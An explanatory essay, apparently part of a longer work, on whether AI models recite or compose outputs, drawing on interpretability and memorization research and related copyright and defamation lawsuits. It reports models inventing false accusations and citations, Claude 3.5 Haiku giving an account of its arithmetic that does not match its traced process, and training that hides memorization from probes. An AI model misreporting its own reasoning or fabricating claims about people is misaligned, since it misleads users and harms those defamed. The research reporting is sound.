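Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argued in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that recitation relies heavily on ordinary language ability. They trained two copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy was also trained repeatedly on certain new passages until it could recite them. The other copy still predicted about 25% of the memorized tokens correctly. For the remaining tokens, the researchers transferred activations from the first copy into the second. This could make the second copy produce the next memorized token or two, but almost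 never the next four. When it worked, the second copy's own components could usually do the processing, although they had been trained only on other text.

Later studies found small parts of a model that control recitation. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125m, a small open model, could continue perfectly for fifty tokens. They shortened each prompt until the model departed from the original text, which showed them the word the recitation depended on. One memorized biography describes Fazalur Rehman as a Pakistani field hockey player. After "Pakistani", the model's top prediction was "politician", but when the researchers supplied "field", it continued with "hockey", as in the original.

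The researchers swapped activations between pairs like this one and identified 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model's total, that controlled whether recitation began, and as few as 14 that controlled whether it continued. Disrupting the 141 also interrupted recitations already under way, and the memorized token was then the model's top prediction in 12% of cases, down from 97%. The 14 could not reliably start a recitation. The researchers tested only one small model, and the circuits performed poorly when connections were disabled in other ways, such as setting them to zero.

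Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked memorized passages through the training of the Pythia models. For each model they chose 32 memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data, 32 with five or fewer, and equal numbers of passages that the finished model could not recite. In the version with a billion weights, the error on the memorized passages began to diverge from the error on the others within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the memorized tokens, nearly double the rate for the others. Its scores on a grammar test levelled off at about the same point, so it was learning to recite and to write grammatically at the same time.

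The study also helps explain why models usually need many copies of a text to memorize it. Each copy of a repeated passage changed weights in the lower layers to make the model more likely to recite it. Training on other text and weight decay kept undoing this change, and further copies restored it. The few rare passages that the model memorized anyway depended on weight changes that other training hardly disturbed.

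Eichin and colleagues then set to zero the weights that had contributed most to memorization, at most 0.002% of the model's weights. The model stopped reciting the sampled passages, and its predictions for the control passages barely changed. In the models with up to a billion weights, switching off a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger starts the recitation while the text itself is spread more widely through the model. This would explain why changing so few weights can stop recitation even though, as Huang and colleagues found, it draws on the whole model. Huang and colleagues' tests of forgetting methods fit this explanation. After these methods had apparently removed memorized passages, changing the wording or length of the prompt raised the share of those passages that a model could recite in full from 22% to 56%.

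### Removing recitation from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, tested how much a model's other abilities suffer when it can no longer recite. Their method uses an approximation of H, the table in the influence formula that records how sharply the loss rises when the weights change.

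A change to the weights that ruins one memorized passage may leave all other text unaffected, whereas a change that damages the model's grammar makes every text harder to predict. Suppose moving the weights in one direction adds 1 to the loss on each of 1,000 texts, and moving them in another adds 100 to the loss on one text and nothing to the rest. The average increase is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Averaged over many texts, the loss therefore looks nearly flat in directions that affect only particular passages, however steep it is for those passages.

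The researchers split the weights in three layers of OLMo 2 7B into components, ranked them by average steepness, kept the steepest ones that made up 60% of the total steepness, and removed the rest. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of the test passages. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of those from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. With a rival method, which is trained on a list of passages to suppress, the model could still recite 60% of the quotations because they were not on the list.

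| Task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, lowering the typical probability it assigned to the correct next token from about 5.3% to 4.4%. Even so, the model lost nearly all its ability to recite and almost none of its ability to reason, which would be hard to explain if its apparent reasoning were only recitation.

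Arithmetic and factual recall fell in between. In one test the model had to add up the sheep in three cities. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized sums or needs narrow, precise components to calculate. The edit hardly affected recall of the most common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Rarely mentioned facts about people seem to depend on the same sort of specialized weights as recited text, even when the model states them in new words.

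The researchers do not claim to have erased the memorized passages, which further training might bring back.

### Tracing a composed answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied composition directly by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, produced individual answers. They built a more readable imitation of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They used it to graph the features that led to a particular token, then tested the graph by suppressing or swapping those features in the real model.

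The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could have combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is strong evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so both a shortcut and a two-step inference contributed to the answer.

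The researchers also asked for a rhyming couplet that began with a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, inserting a feature for a new final word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time, and the rest of the line usually led up to it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

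Other experiments bear on the legal difference between information and expression. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity that handled the meaning was the same in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This supports OpenAI's argument that a model can hold a fact separately from anyone's wording, though finding an opposite is far simpler than reporting the news.

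Recall and calculation can also combine in a single answer. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another, using a memorized table of single-digit sums. When asked how it got 95, it produced an explanation of the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation came from what people write about addition and did not match the process the researchers had traced. Likewise, if someone asks a chatbot where it found an accusation, the reply is also generated text and may be unrelated to how the accusation arose.

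### Why a model invents facts about a name it recognizes

The same study offers an explanation for some of the false statements that models make about real people. Before developers train a model to hold conversations, it completes whatever text it receives. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known athlete, but the name of a sport is the most likely kind of word to come next.

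In the chat format, the model replied that it could find no record of an athlete named Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Other features, which represent people and subjects the model has learned about, switch this group off. Michael Jordan's name activates such features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, in some cases chess.

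A model can recognize a person's name without knowing the answer to a question about them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, and once the model began to answer, it gave a plausible title from his field. When the researchers suppressed the features for known names, the model declined to answer. It had also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

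The title's wording came from the training data, but the claim that Karpathy wrote the paper was false, and the model could produce it even if no training document contained it. It was enough that Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is about deep learning. A chatbot could accuse a lender in the same way. If the model learned the lender's name from articles about the taxi trade, and many articles about lending scandals mention forged papers, it could connect the two without any source for the accusation. The company would then have no other provider of the information to name under Section 230.

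This may be how ChatGPT came to accuse the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, but nobody has traced that answer, and OpenAI's model may work differently. The explanation is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers had to push features far beyond their normal levels to change its answers, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan.

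A false answer also does not prove that the model lacked the correct information. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts when given the passage that originally preceded them. Without extra reasoning, the same models could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts. A chatbot might therefore accuse the lender of forgery even though its weights contain the report that cleared him.

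### What an expert witness could say

To explain how a model produced a particular answer, an expert would need the full conversation and the weights of that exact version of the model. For a commercial chatbot, getting these would require the company's cooperation or a court order. Results from Pythia or Claude 3.5 Haiku would be weak evidence about ChatGPT.

With that access, the expert could make a good case that the model had recited a long passage. The expert would first run a matched comparison to rule out ordinary prediction, and could then use other memorized texts to find the components that control recitation and switch them off. If the model no longer wrote the passage but still predicted similar unseen text as well as before, that would support testimony that this output depended on memorization. It would not show which document the passage came from or rule out other copies of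 the text in the weights.

Proving that the model composed a passage is much harder. Failing to find a known signature of recitation is poor evidence of composition, because the test may have missed it. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes three cases in which the verdict on whether a model had memorized something changed with the choice of measure. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, training a model to hide the signature sometimes reversed the probe's readings, so that it got almost every answer wrong. An auditor might take such a low score as proof of deletion, but reversing the probe's answers would make almost all of them right. An opposing lawyer should ask whether the expert chose the measure before seeing the results.

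There is also no agreed boundary between recitation and composition. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, could draw one only because they had invented the language their models learned. A model that knew the rules perfectly would give each grammatical sentence a probability of about one in two million, so they attributed anything higher to memorization. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for English. Even in the invented language, the larger models passed that threshold gradually as training went on.

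An expert can sometimes find positive evidence that a model composed its answer. If swapping Texas for California inside the model changes the answer to Sacramento, the expert can testify that the model combined facts to reach it. For the accusation against the lender, the expert might find that the familiar name had suppressed the "can't answer" features and that restoring them made the model decline. This would help the lender, but proving that nobody had made the accusation before would take a search of the training data.

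Such a finding would be far from certain even if the company cooperated. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their imitation of the model also leaves the attention heads unexplained. Each graph covers one token, so explaining a 200-word answer in full would take about 270 graphs. The graphs for a recalled phrase and for the new sentence around it might look quite different, so an expert could more safely testify about a particular phrase or claim than about the whole answer.

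## Do image generators copy or compose?

Tracing one phrase through a language model gives an expert only a partial account of how the model produced it. With small image generators, however, researchers can predict most of a picture before the model generates it and identify the training images that its parts resemble.

### Removing noise step by step

Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and many other image generators are diffusion models, which are programs that remove noise from pictures. During training, the computer takes a picture, adds random noise to it, and has the model predict the noise. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give the rule for each pixel:

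noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* runs from 1 (the original picture) to 0 (pure noise). If *a* is 0.64, a pixel with an original value of 0.5 and noise of 0.2 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The model receives the whole noisy picture and should predict the noise value, 0.2, for that pixel. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

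To make a new picture, the software starts from random noise. The model predicts the noise in it, the software removes a little of that noise, and the cycle repeats until a clean picture remains. If the user typed a prompt, the software converts it into numbers that the model receives at every step. Different starting noise usually leads to a different picture, much as random sampling gives a chatbot different answers to the same question.

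### Why a perfect learner could only copy

A model that learned this task perfectly from a limited set of images could never draw anything new, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the original picture, and the estimate with the smallest average error is a weighted average of the training images:

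best estimate = sum of (each training image × the probability that the noisy picture came from it)

Suppose the training set contains two images of nine pixels each, one all white (every pixel is +1) and one all black (every pixel is −1). Early in the process, when *a* is 0.01, the picture is almost pure noise. If its nine values add up to 1, there is a 55% chance that the original was white. The best estimate for every pixel is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, a grey slightly lighter than the midpoint.

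The software moves the picture a little towards that grey. This makes white more probable, so the next estimate is whiter. When *a* reaches 0.5, a total of 1 would make white 94% probable. The process ends with exactly the white image, or with the black one if the starting noise leans the other way.

A model trained on a billion images would get the same feedback. Any originality in a diffusion model's pictures must therefore come from its failure to learn the training task perfectly. This failure suits the developers, who already have the training images and want new pictures like them.

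### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied diffusion models made only of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. These networks estimate each pixel only from the surrounding pixels and apply the same calculation at every position. The researchers worked out what images a model would produce if it learned the task as well as these two limits allow.

| Limits on the model | What it can draw |
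|---|---|
| None | Exact training images |
| Same calculation at every position | Training images shifted up, down or sideways |
| Sees only the surrounding pixels | Mosaics of patches from different training images, each patch in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any image and any position |

With both limits, the model can produce a great many new pictures from just the black and white images. If it uses only the 3 × 3 square around each pixel, it can generate any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own square. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, and a grid 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join allows nearly five million such striped patterns.

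To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli ran their formulas and the trained models from the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures, which were small images of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect match, and found a median between about 0.9 and 0.96, depending on the network and the images. The formulas required no training, although the researchers set the size of the patches by measuring the trained networks.

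The theory also explains why image generators draw people with too many limbs. The patches shrink as the noise disappears, and near the end they are less than about five pixels wide. A model may therefore start a sleeve on one side of a shirt without accounting for the two sleeves it has already drawn elsewhere. The formulas predicted particular three-legged trousers that the trained models then drew.

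Larger generators usually add attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For one such model, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only copies training images. Attention seemed to turn the mosaic into coherent objects. The theory is therefore weaker evidence about commercial generators, which also follow text prompts.

An artist's lawyer could fairly call the small models' pictures collages, but copyright protects expression, and a five-by-five-pixel patch contains hardly any. The larger patches used early in the process matter more because they set the picture's layout.

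### Why training usually stops before copying begins

Even a network with enough weights to copy its whole training set usually doesn't, because it learns to copy last. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. The pictures became good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps for each image in the set, so a model trained on 1,000 faces would start copying after about 300,000 steps. A developer who stops training between the two points gets good pictures that are not copies.

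According to the researchers, the delay occurs because neural networks learn smooth, general patterns, such as the usual arrangement of a face, long before they learn sharp details specific to single images. Once the training set is large enough for the size of the network, the model cannot copy it no matter how long training continues.

An image generator trained on enough pictures can depend very little on any one of them. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained two models on sets of faces with no photograph in common, then gave both the same starting noise. With 100 or fewer photographs in each set, each model reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly the same face, and it did not resemble any photograph in either set. No photograph in the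 first set can have been essential to that face, because the second model generated it without any of them.

This result fits the patch theory if two large collections of faces contain nearly the same patches. But faces are unusually alike, and a model cannot learn an obscure painter's most distinctive subject from other people's pictures, so the experiment is weaker evidence about rare images.

Image generators sometimes produce the same picture from different starting noise, even though it matches no training image. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, calls such pictures spurious. They are most common when the training set has just become too large for the model to memorize. So a picture that a generator produces repeatedly may not be in its training data.

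### Counting reproduced training images

Nasr and colleagues looked for copies in Stable Diffusion's output by taking the 350,000 images that appeared most often in its training data and generating 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers compared those pictures with the training images. They found 109 near-copies, about one for every 3,200 images they targeted.

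The 109 copies can't be used to estimate a copying rate for the full training set of 160 million images, because the researchers searched only where copying was most likely. Most of the images they recovered appeared at least 100 times in the data. But a model can also copy an image that isn't repeated. Google's larger Imagen model reproduced three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data, along with 23 of the 1,000 images repeated most.

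Pictures can also match by coincidence, just as short phrases can. When the researchers tested smaller models and set a strict limit on how much two matching pictures could differ, nearly all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes. They then counted a picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training image than to other similar ones.

These findings could matter in a case like Getty's against Stability AI, where the London judge had no memorized image to consider. There is less evidence about Midjourney, though *GenAI Confessions* (2025) includes tests on ten images that version 6 appears to have memorized.

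### Protected characters

When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognizable picture that was not close to any training image, so they did not count it as memorized. Copyright does not cover Obama's face, but it does protect a distinctive character, such as Disney's Darth Vader, as part of the expression in the works where the character appears. The generated pictures of Vader's bicycle accident in Telford may therefore infringe, even though no training image showed that scene.

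The rule is older than AI. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a man who built and sold replicas of the Batmobile, holding that the car was a protected character. The rule doesn't protect general ideas. Anyone may draw a masked superhero who climbs walls, but not one with Spider-Man's red and blue suit and web markings, unless it is fair use.

The conditions that prevent memorization can make this problem worse. A model may reproduce a film still that it trained on many times. If it trains instead on thousands of different pictures of Spider-Man, it is less likely to reproduce any one of them, but it still learns what the character looks like. Removing duplicates and stopping training early would reduce copies of particular images but would probably do little to stop the model from drawing the character.

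### Disney and Universal against Midjourney

Such pictures are central to the lawsuit that Disney and Universal filed against Midjourney in June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) sets Midjourney's pictures of Yoda, Shrek, the Minions and many other characters beside the studios' own. Most of the prompts named the character, but the studios say that "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man and "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* These two examples are more damaging because, if the studios are right, Midjourney cannot say that the user supplied the character.

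The studios also allege that Midjourney "accessed the data" its service stores about their works. If they mean that the software looks up saved pictures, diffusion models do not work that way. But their claim about outputs does not depend on how the software makes a picture, because the alleged infringement is in what the picture shows.

Midjourney replied that its system learns the way people learn to paint, by absorbing patterns and not by memorizing individual artworks. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports that it also pleaded fair use and blamed its users for any infringement. The comparison with painters helps Midjourney defend its training, but it is a poor defence of the pictures it generates, because a painter who learned that way could still infringe by selling portraits of Darth Vader.

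Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, so Midjourney must make its argument about users under copyright law. The studios say Midjourney makes the copies itself. In case a court disagrees, they also claim it is liable for its subscribers' infringement (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025).

In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers for their customers' infringement in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. In July, Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject a claim of contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe, from the studios suing it. Midjourney argued that the studios had not alleged that it actively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that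 intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Even if Midjourney wins this motion, the studios can still claim that Midjourney itself copies the characters. If a court later held that only subscribers make the copies, the studios might have nobody else to sue. Volokh raised a similar objection to giving chatbots immunity for libel.

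Midjourney also sought every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried, including those that produced nothing useful. On June 15, 2026, the court refused because the unused prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, worries that this makes it harder to learn how difficult it was to obtain an infringing picture. Her concern is reasonable, since a few striking examples are weaker evidence if they took thousands of attempts. But the case also involves tens of millions of prompts from subscribers associated with the studios' works, and the parties were agreeing on how to sample them. That sample should be better evidence of what users receive than the lawyers' prompts.

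In the same ruling, the court rejected Midjourney's argument that the studios' own use of similar AI would show that its technology is transformative. But it ordered the studios to hand over some documents about consumer-facing AI images of their characters, because those documents are relevant to market harm.

The case now includes a similar suit by Warner Bros. The judge's deadline for private mediation passed on August 19, 2026. On September 29, a magistrate judge approved a plan under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). As of mid-October, Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion about contributory infringement.

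With the training data, the studios' experts can count how many pictures of each character Midjourney copied and check whether any output reproduces one of them. Both results would be relevant to the claim about training. To decide whether a generated picture of Spider-Man infringes, the court will mainly need to compare it with the character.

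## What changes when the system looks up pages before it answers?

A chatbot that works from its weights opens no documents while it writes, and neither does a diffusion model while it generates an image. If a chatbot looks up web pages, the company can keep a record of the ones it fetched. The lender's lawyer might then have five pages to read instead of trillions of tokens of training data. The company can also name a particular website as the source of the accusation, so its argument that it only passes along other people's content should be strongest when the chatbot searches the web.

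### From the question to the answer

OpenAI added web browsing to ChatGPT in early 2023, because the model knew nothing about events after its training ended. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief against the news publishers, calls the feature Browse. With the details that PPC Land adds, it works like this:

1. The system turns the user's question into a search query and adds context. "When does MoMA open today" becomes "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026".
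2. It sends the query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which returns links and short snippets.
3. The model picks the results that look relevant, and the system requests those pages from their websites.
4. Browse selects a limited excerpt from each page and gives it to the model along with the question. The user does not see the excerpts.
5. The model writes an answer, and the user receives it with links to the pages.

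In the fifth step, the model writes the answer the same way it would without a search, so it can misread an excerpt, merge two excerpts about different companies, or add something it learned in training. The links therefore identify pages the system found, but they do not prove that every sentence came from one of them.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries written by a generative model and shown with the ordinary search results. In January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes". It connected the shop with other companies and with subscription traps, listed typical features of the supposed scam and gave advice on what to do about it. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention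 the publisher.

The publisher and its subsidiary GeraMond complained to Google on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced much the same text. They went to the Munich Regional Court, which had ruled on ChatGPT's song lyrics a few months earlier. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

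Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically. Under German case law, a search engine has to act against a page in its results only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, and Google said the publishers' complaints had not shown one. The court held that this rule did not apply because the overview was Google's own content. The software had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice. Above all, the court wrote, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies.

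These two reasons can lead to different results. If the law firm really had accused the publisher and Google's software had accurately reworded the accusation, the overview would still be Google's own statement under the first reason but not under the second. The second reason carries over better to Section 230, where the question is who provided the information. The Munich court did not have to choose between the reasons because both applied to Google's overview.

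Google also argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users knew they should check it. The court replied that people are liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article. The overview made sense by itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The missing warning distinguishes the case from *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI win.

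The court reasoned that a search engine cannot investigate every page it lists, but that Google could have prevented the harm by comparing its own summary with the few pages behind it. Google had not done so even after the publishers complained. The publishers could not sue whoever wrote the linked pages, because those pages had never accused them. Volokh raises the same objection to immunity for chatbots, though here the system did have sources. For these reasons, the court also denied Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that store other people's content.

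The court gave little weight to Google's own freedom of expression. It reasoned that an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it expressed nobody's conviction, and that the feature was mainly a business activity. Google could fairly object that the court treated the overview as Google's statement when assigning liability but hardly as Google's opinion when weighing its rights. However, the court also reasoned that the opinion rested on a false connection between the companies.

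Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling is also provisional. The publishers only had to make their account credible. They did so with a sworn statement that they had no ties to the other companies, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. German law does not require fault for this kind of order, so the court did not decide whether Google would owe damages.

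Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Germany* lists the injunction as in force. Other German courts may not always follow the Munich court's reasoning. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with another German decision on AI output and finds that the courts took different approaches, although both asked whether users would understand the output as the provider's own statement.

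### American suits over search summaries

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed late in 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to its complaint, former customers said they had searched on Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and its complaint alleges that none of the pages Google linked to supported the claim, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*.

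If that is right, the case closely resembles the one in Munich, and Google would have trouble identifying anyone else who provided the information. Even if one of the linked pages described a lawsuit against a different solar company, its author would have written nothing about Wolf River. Google's summary would have added the false part, which is what courts look for under the material contribution test.

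No court has reached that question in Wolf River's case. Google moved the case to federal court, where lawyers generally expect judges to be more willing to dismiss, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had acted too late. Wolf River had served its complaint with a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages for 2024, so Google knew from the start that the case was large enough for federal court. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Bryan sent the case back to state court.

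A man has sued Google for defamation in Illinois, alleging that an AI Overview reported he had a drug conviction and a life sentence for multiple murders. A motion to dismiss was pending in November 2025, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025).

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google concerns, according to Judge Adams, the chatbots Bard, Gemini and Gemma, not Google's search summaries, though it is often grouped with these cases. If the chatbots invented their sources, as he alleges, their citations do not show that they looked anything up. A model can write a plausible reference from its weights alone, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. In Wolf River's case, the pages apparently exist, so anyone can compare them with the summary.

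### Browsing and copyright

The Munich court held Google liable partly because Google's software had answered in its own words. In New York, OpenAI defends both training and browsing by arguing that its software also uses its own words.

Browsing involves new copying, separate from training, so it needs its own defence. OpenAI mainly argues that Browse copies articles to extract facts. Journalists write to engage readers, OpenAI says, whereas Browse is a research tool that can read fifty sources and combine their facts. It cites cases in which courts allowed a company to copy protected material to get at the unprotected information inside it, such as the Seventh Circuit's 2003 decision in *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata*.

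OpenAI adds that the excerpts stay hidden from users and that the model limits how many words from any single source can appear in an answer. It says that more than 96% of the copies the publishers complain about were only snippets in Bing's search results, which ChatGPT used to decide what to open. That is a share of copies, not of answers. The other 4% or so include the articles that ChatGPT opened, which matter more to whether it gave users a substitute for them.

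OpenAI built Browse to find current information, which is what newspapers sell. One of its better arguments about training therefore does not work for browsing. OpenAI argues that a model trained on old news cannot reduce demand for today's, and more than 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before its founding in 2015, while two-thirds appeared before 1981. The publishers' complaint that OpenAI's sample of conversations contained too few web searches is also more serious for browsing than for training, because browsing can supply current news.

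The publishers answer that chatbots serve the same purpose as their articles. According to PPC Land, the publishers' brief cites Microsoft's internal records, which show that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to their sites less often than users of ordinary Bing search. The figures are blacked out. The brief also lists tools that other people built on OpenAI's platform, including one called Bypass Paywall and another that extracts the key points of paywalled articles.

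Lost visits are good evidence that readers use chatbots in place of news sites, but weaker evidence of harm under copyright law. Under the Google Books decision, sales lost to readers who wanted only a fact generally do not count as that kind of harm. How well this reasoning fits Browse depends on the answer it gives. An answer that uses a few facts from each of fifty articles takes little from any one of them, but a detailed summary of a single investigation may also reproduce its author's selection and arrangement of the facts, which copyright can protect.

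OpenAI's fallback argument is that the publishers gave permission by not blocking its browsing program. In March 2023 it announced the program's name and explained how to block it with two lines in robots.txt, a file where website owners list what automated programs may fetch. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the paper did not block the program until almost a year later. OpenAI says it could infer consent, as courts have done for search engines.

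A 2013 decision of the same New York court, *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, weighs against OpenAI's argument. The judge there assumed that robots.txt could only admit or exclude all crawlers together, so allowing one did not show consent to another. OpenAI replies that this assumption is wrong, because its programs have separate names and a publisher can block each one. Even so, publishers had a reason to tolerate search engines, which sent them visitors, and that reason hardly applies to chatbots. According to figures the publishers cite from the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, Google fetched two pages for every visitor it sent to a website in 2015, while in June 2025 Google fetched 18 and OpenAI fetched 1,500. OpenAI's argument also could excuse only the copies it made before each publisher blocked it.

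OpenAI has asked Judge Stein to approve Browse without a trial. In their own motion, the publishers challenge copying for web-based answers only in Microsoft's products, because they want the court to decide first whether to penalize OpenAI over its handling of the conversation logs.

Some publishers have sued under antitrust law instead. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, reports that Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, lost suits against Google over traffic they say AI Overviews took from them. Judge Amit Mehta noted that their claims rested on an "expectation", not an agreement with Google. His decision does not affect whether a summary infringes copyright.

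### Testing an answer against its pages

The simplest way to check an answer is to open the pages it links to and look for each claim. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a recent study that found AI Overviews regularly contain facts their cited sources do not support. This check shows whether a page supports a claim, but not whether the model took the claim from that page.

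To find that out, an expert can remove the page from the model's input and ask the question again. This is the run-time version of measuring a training document's influence, and it is far cheaper because nobody has to retrain the model:

effect of a page = ln P(claim, with all the pages) − ln P(claim, without this page)

Suppose the chatbot fetched five pages before it accused the lender of forgery. One was a blog post that made the accusation, and another was a forum thread that repeated it. The numbers in this table are invented.

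| Pages given to the model | Probability that the answer contains the accusation |
|---|---|
| All five | 60% |
| All except the blog post | 58% |
| All except the forum thread | 57% |
| All except the post and the thread | 3% |

Removing the blog post alone has an effect of ln(0.60/0.58), or about 0.03, so an expert who tested only that would wrongly conclude that the post hardly mattered. Removing both pages has an effect of ln(0.60/0.03), or about 3, because together they made the accusation twenty times as likely, and either one alone had nearly the same effect. An expert can test all 32 combinations of five pages, but twenty pages allow more than a million, so the expert would have to test a random sample and estimate each page's contribution from the results.

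Because answers vary, the expert should ask the question hundreds of times under each condition, or use the model's weights to calculate the probability of the original answer. The test also requires the exact excerpts the chatbot read, because the pages may have changed. The company can save both the weights and the excerpts. An outsider who pastes the linked pages into the public chatbot can only roughly approximate the test.

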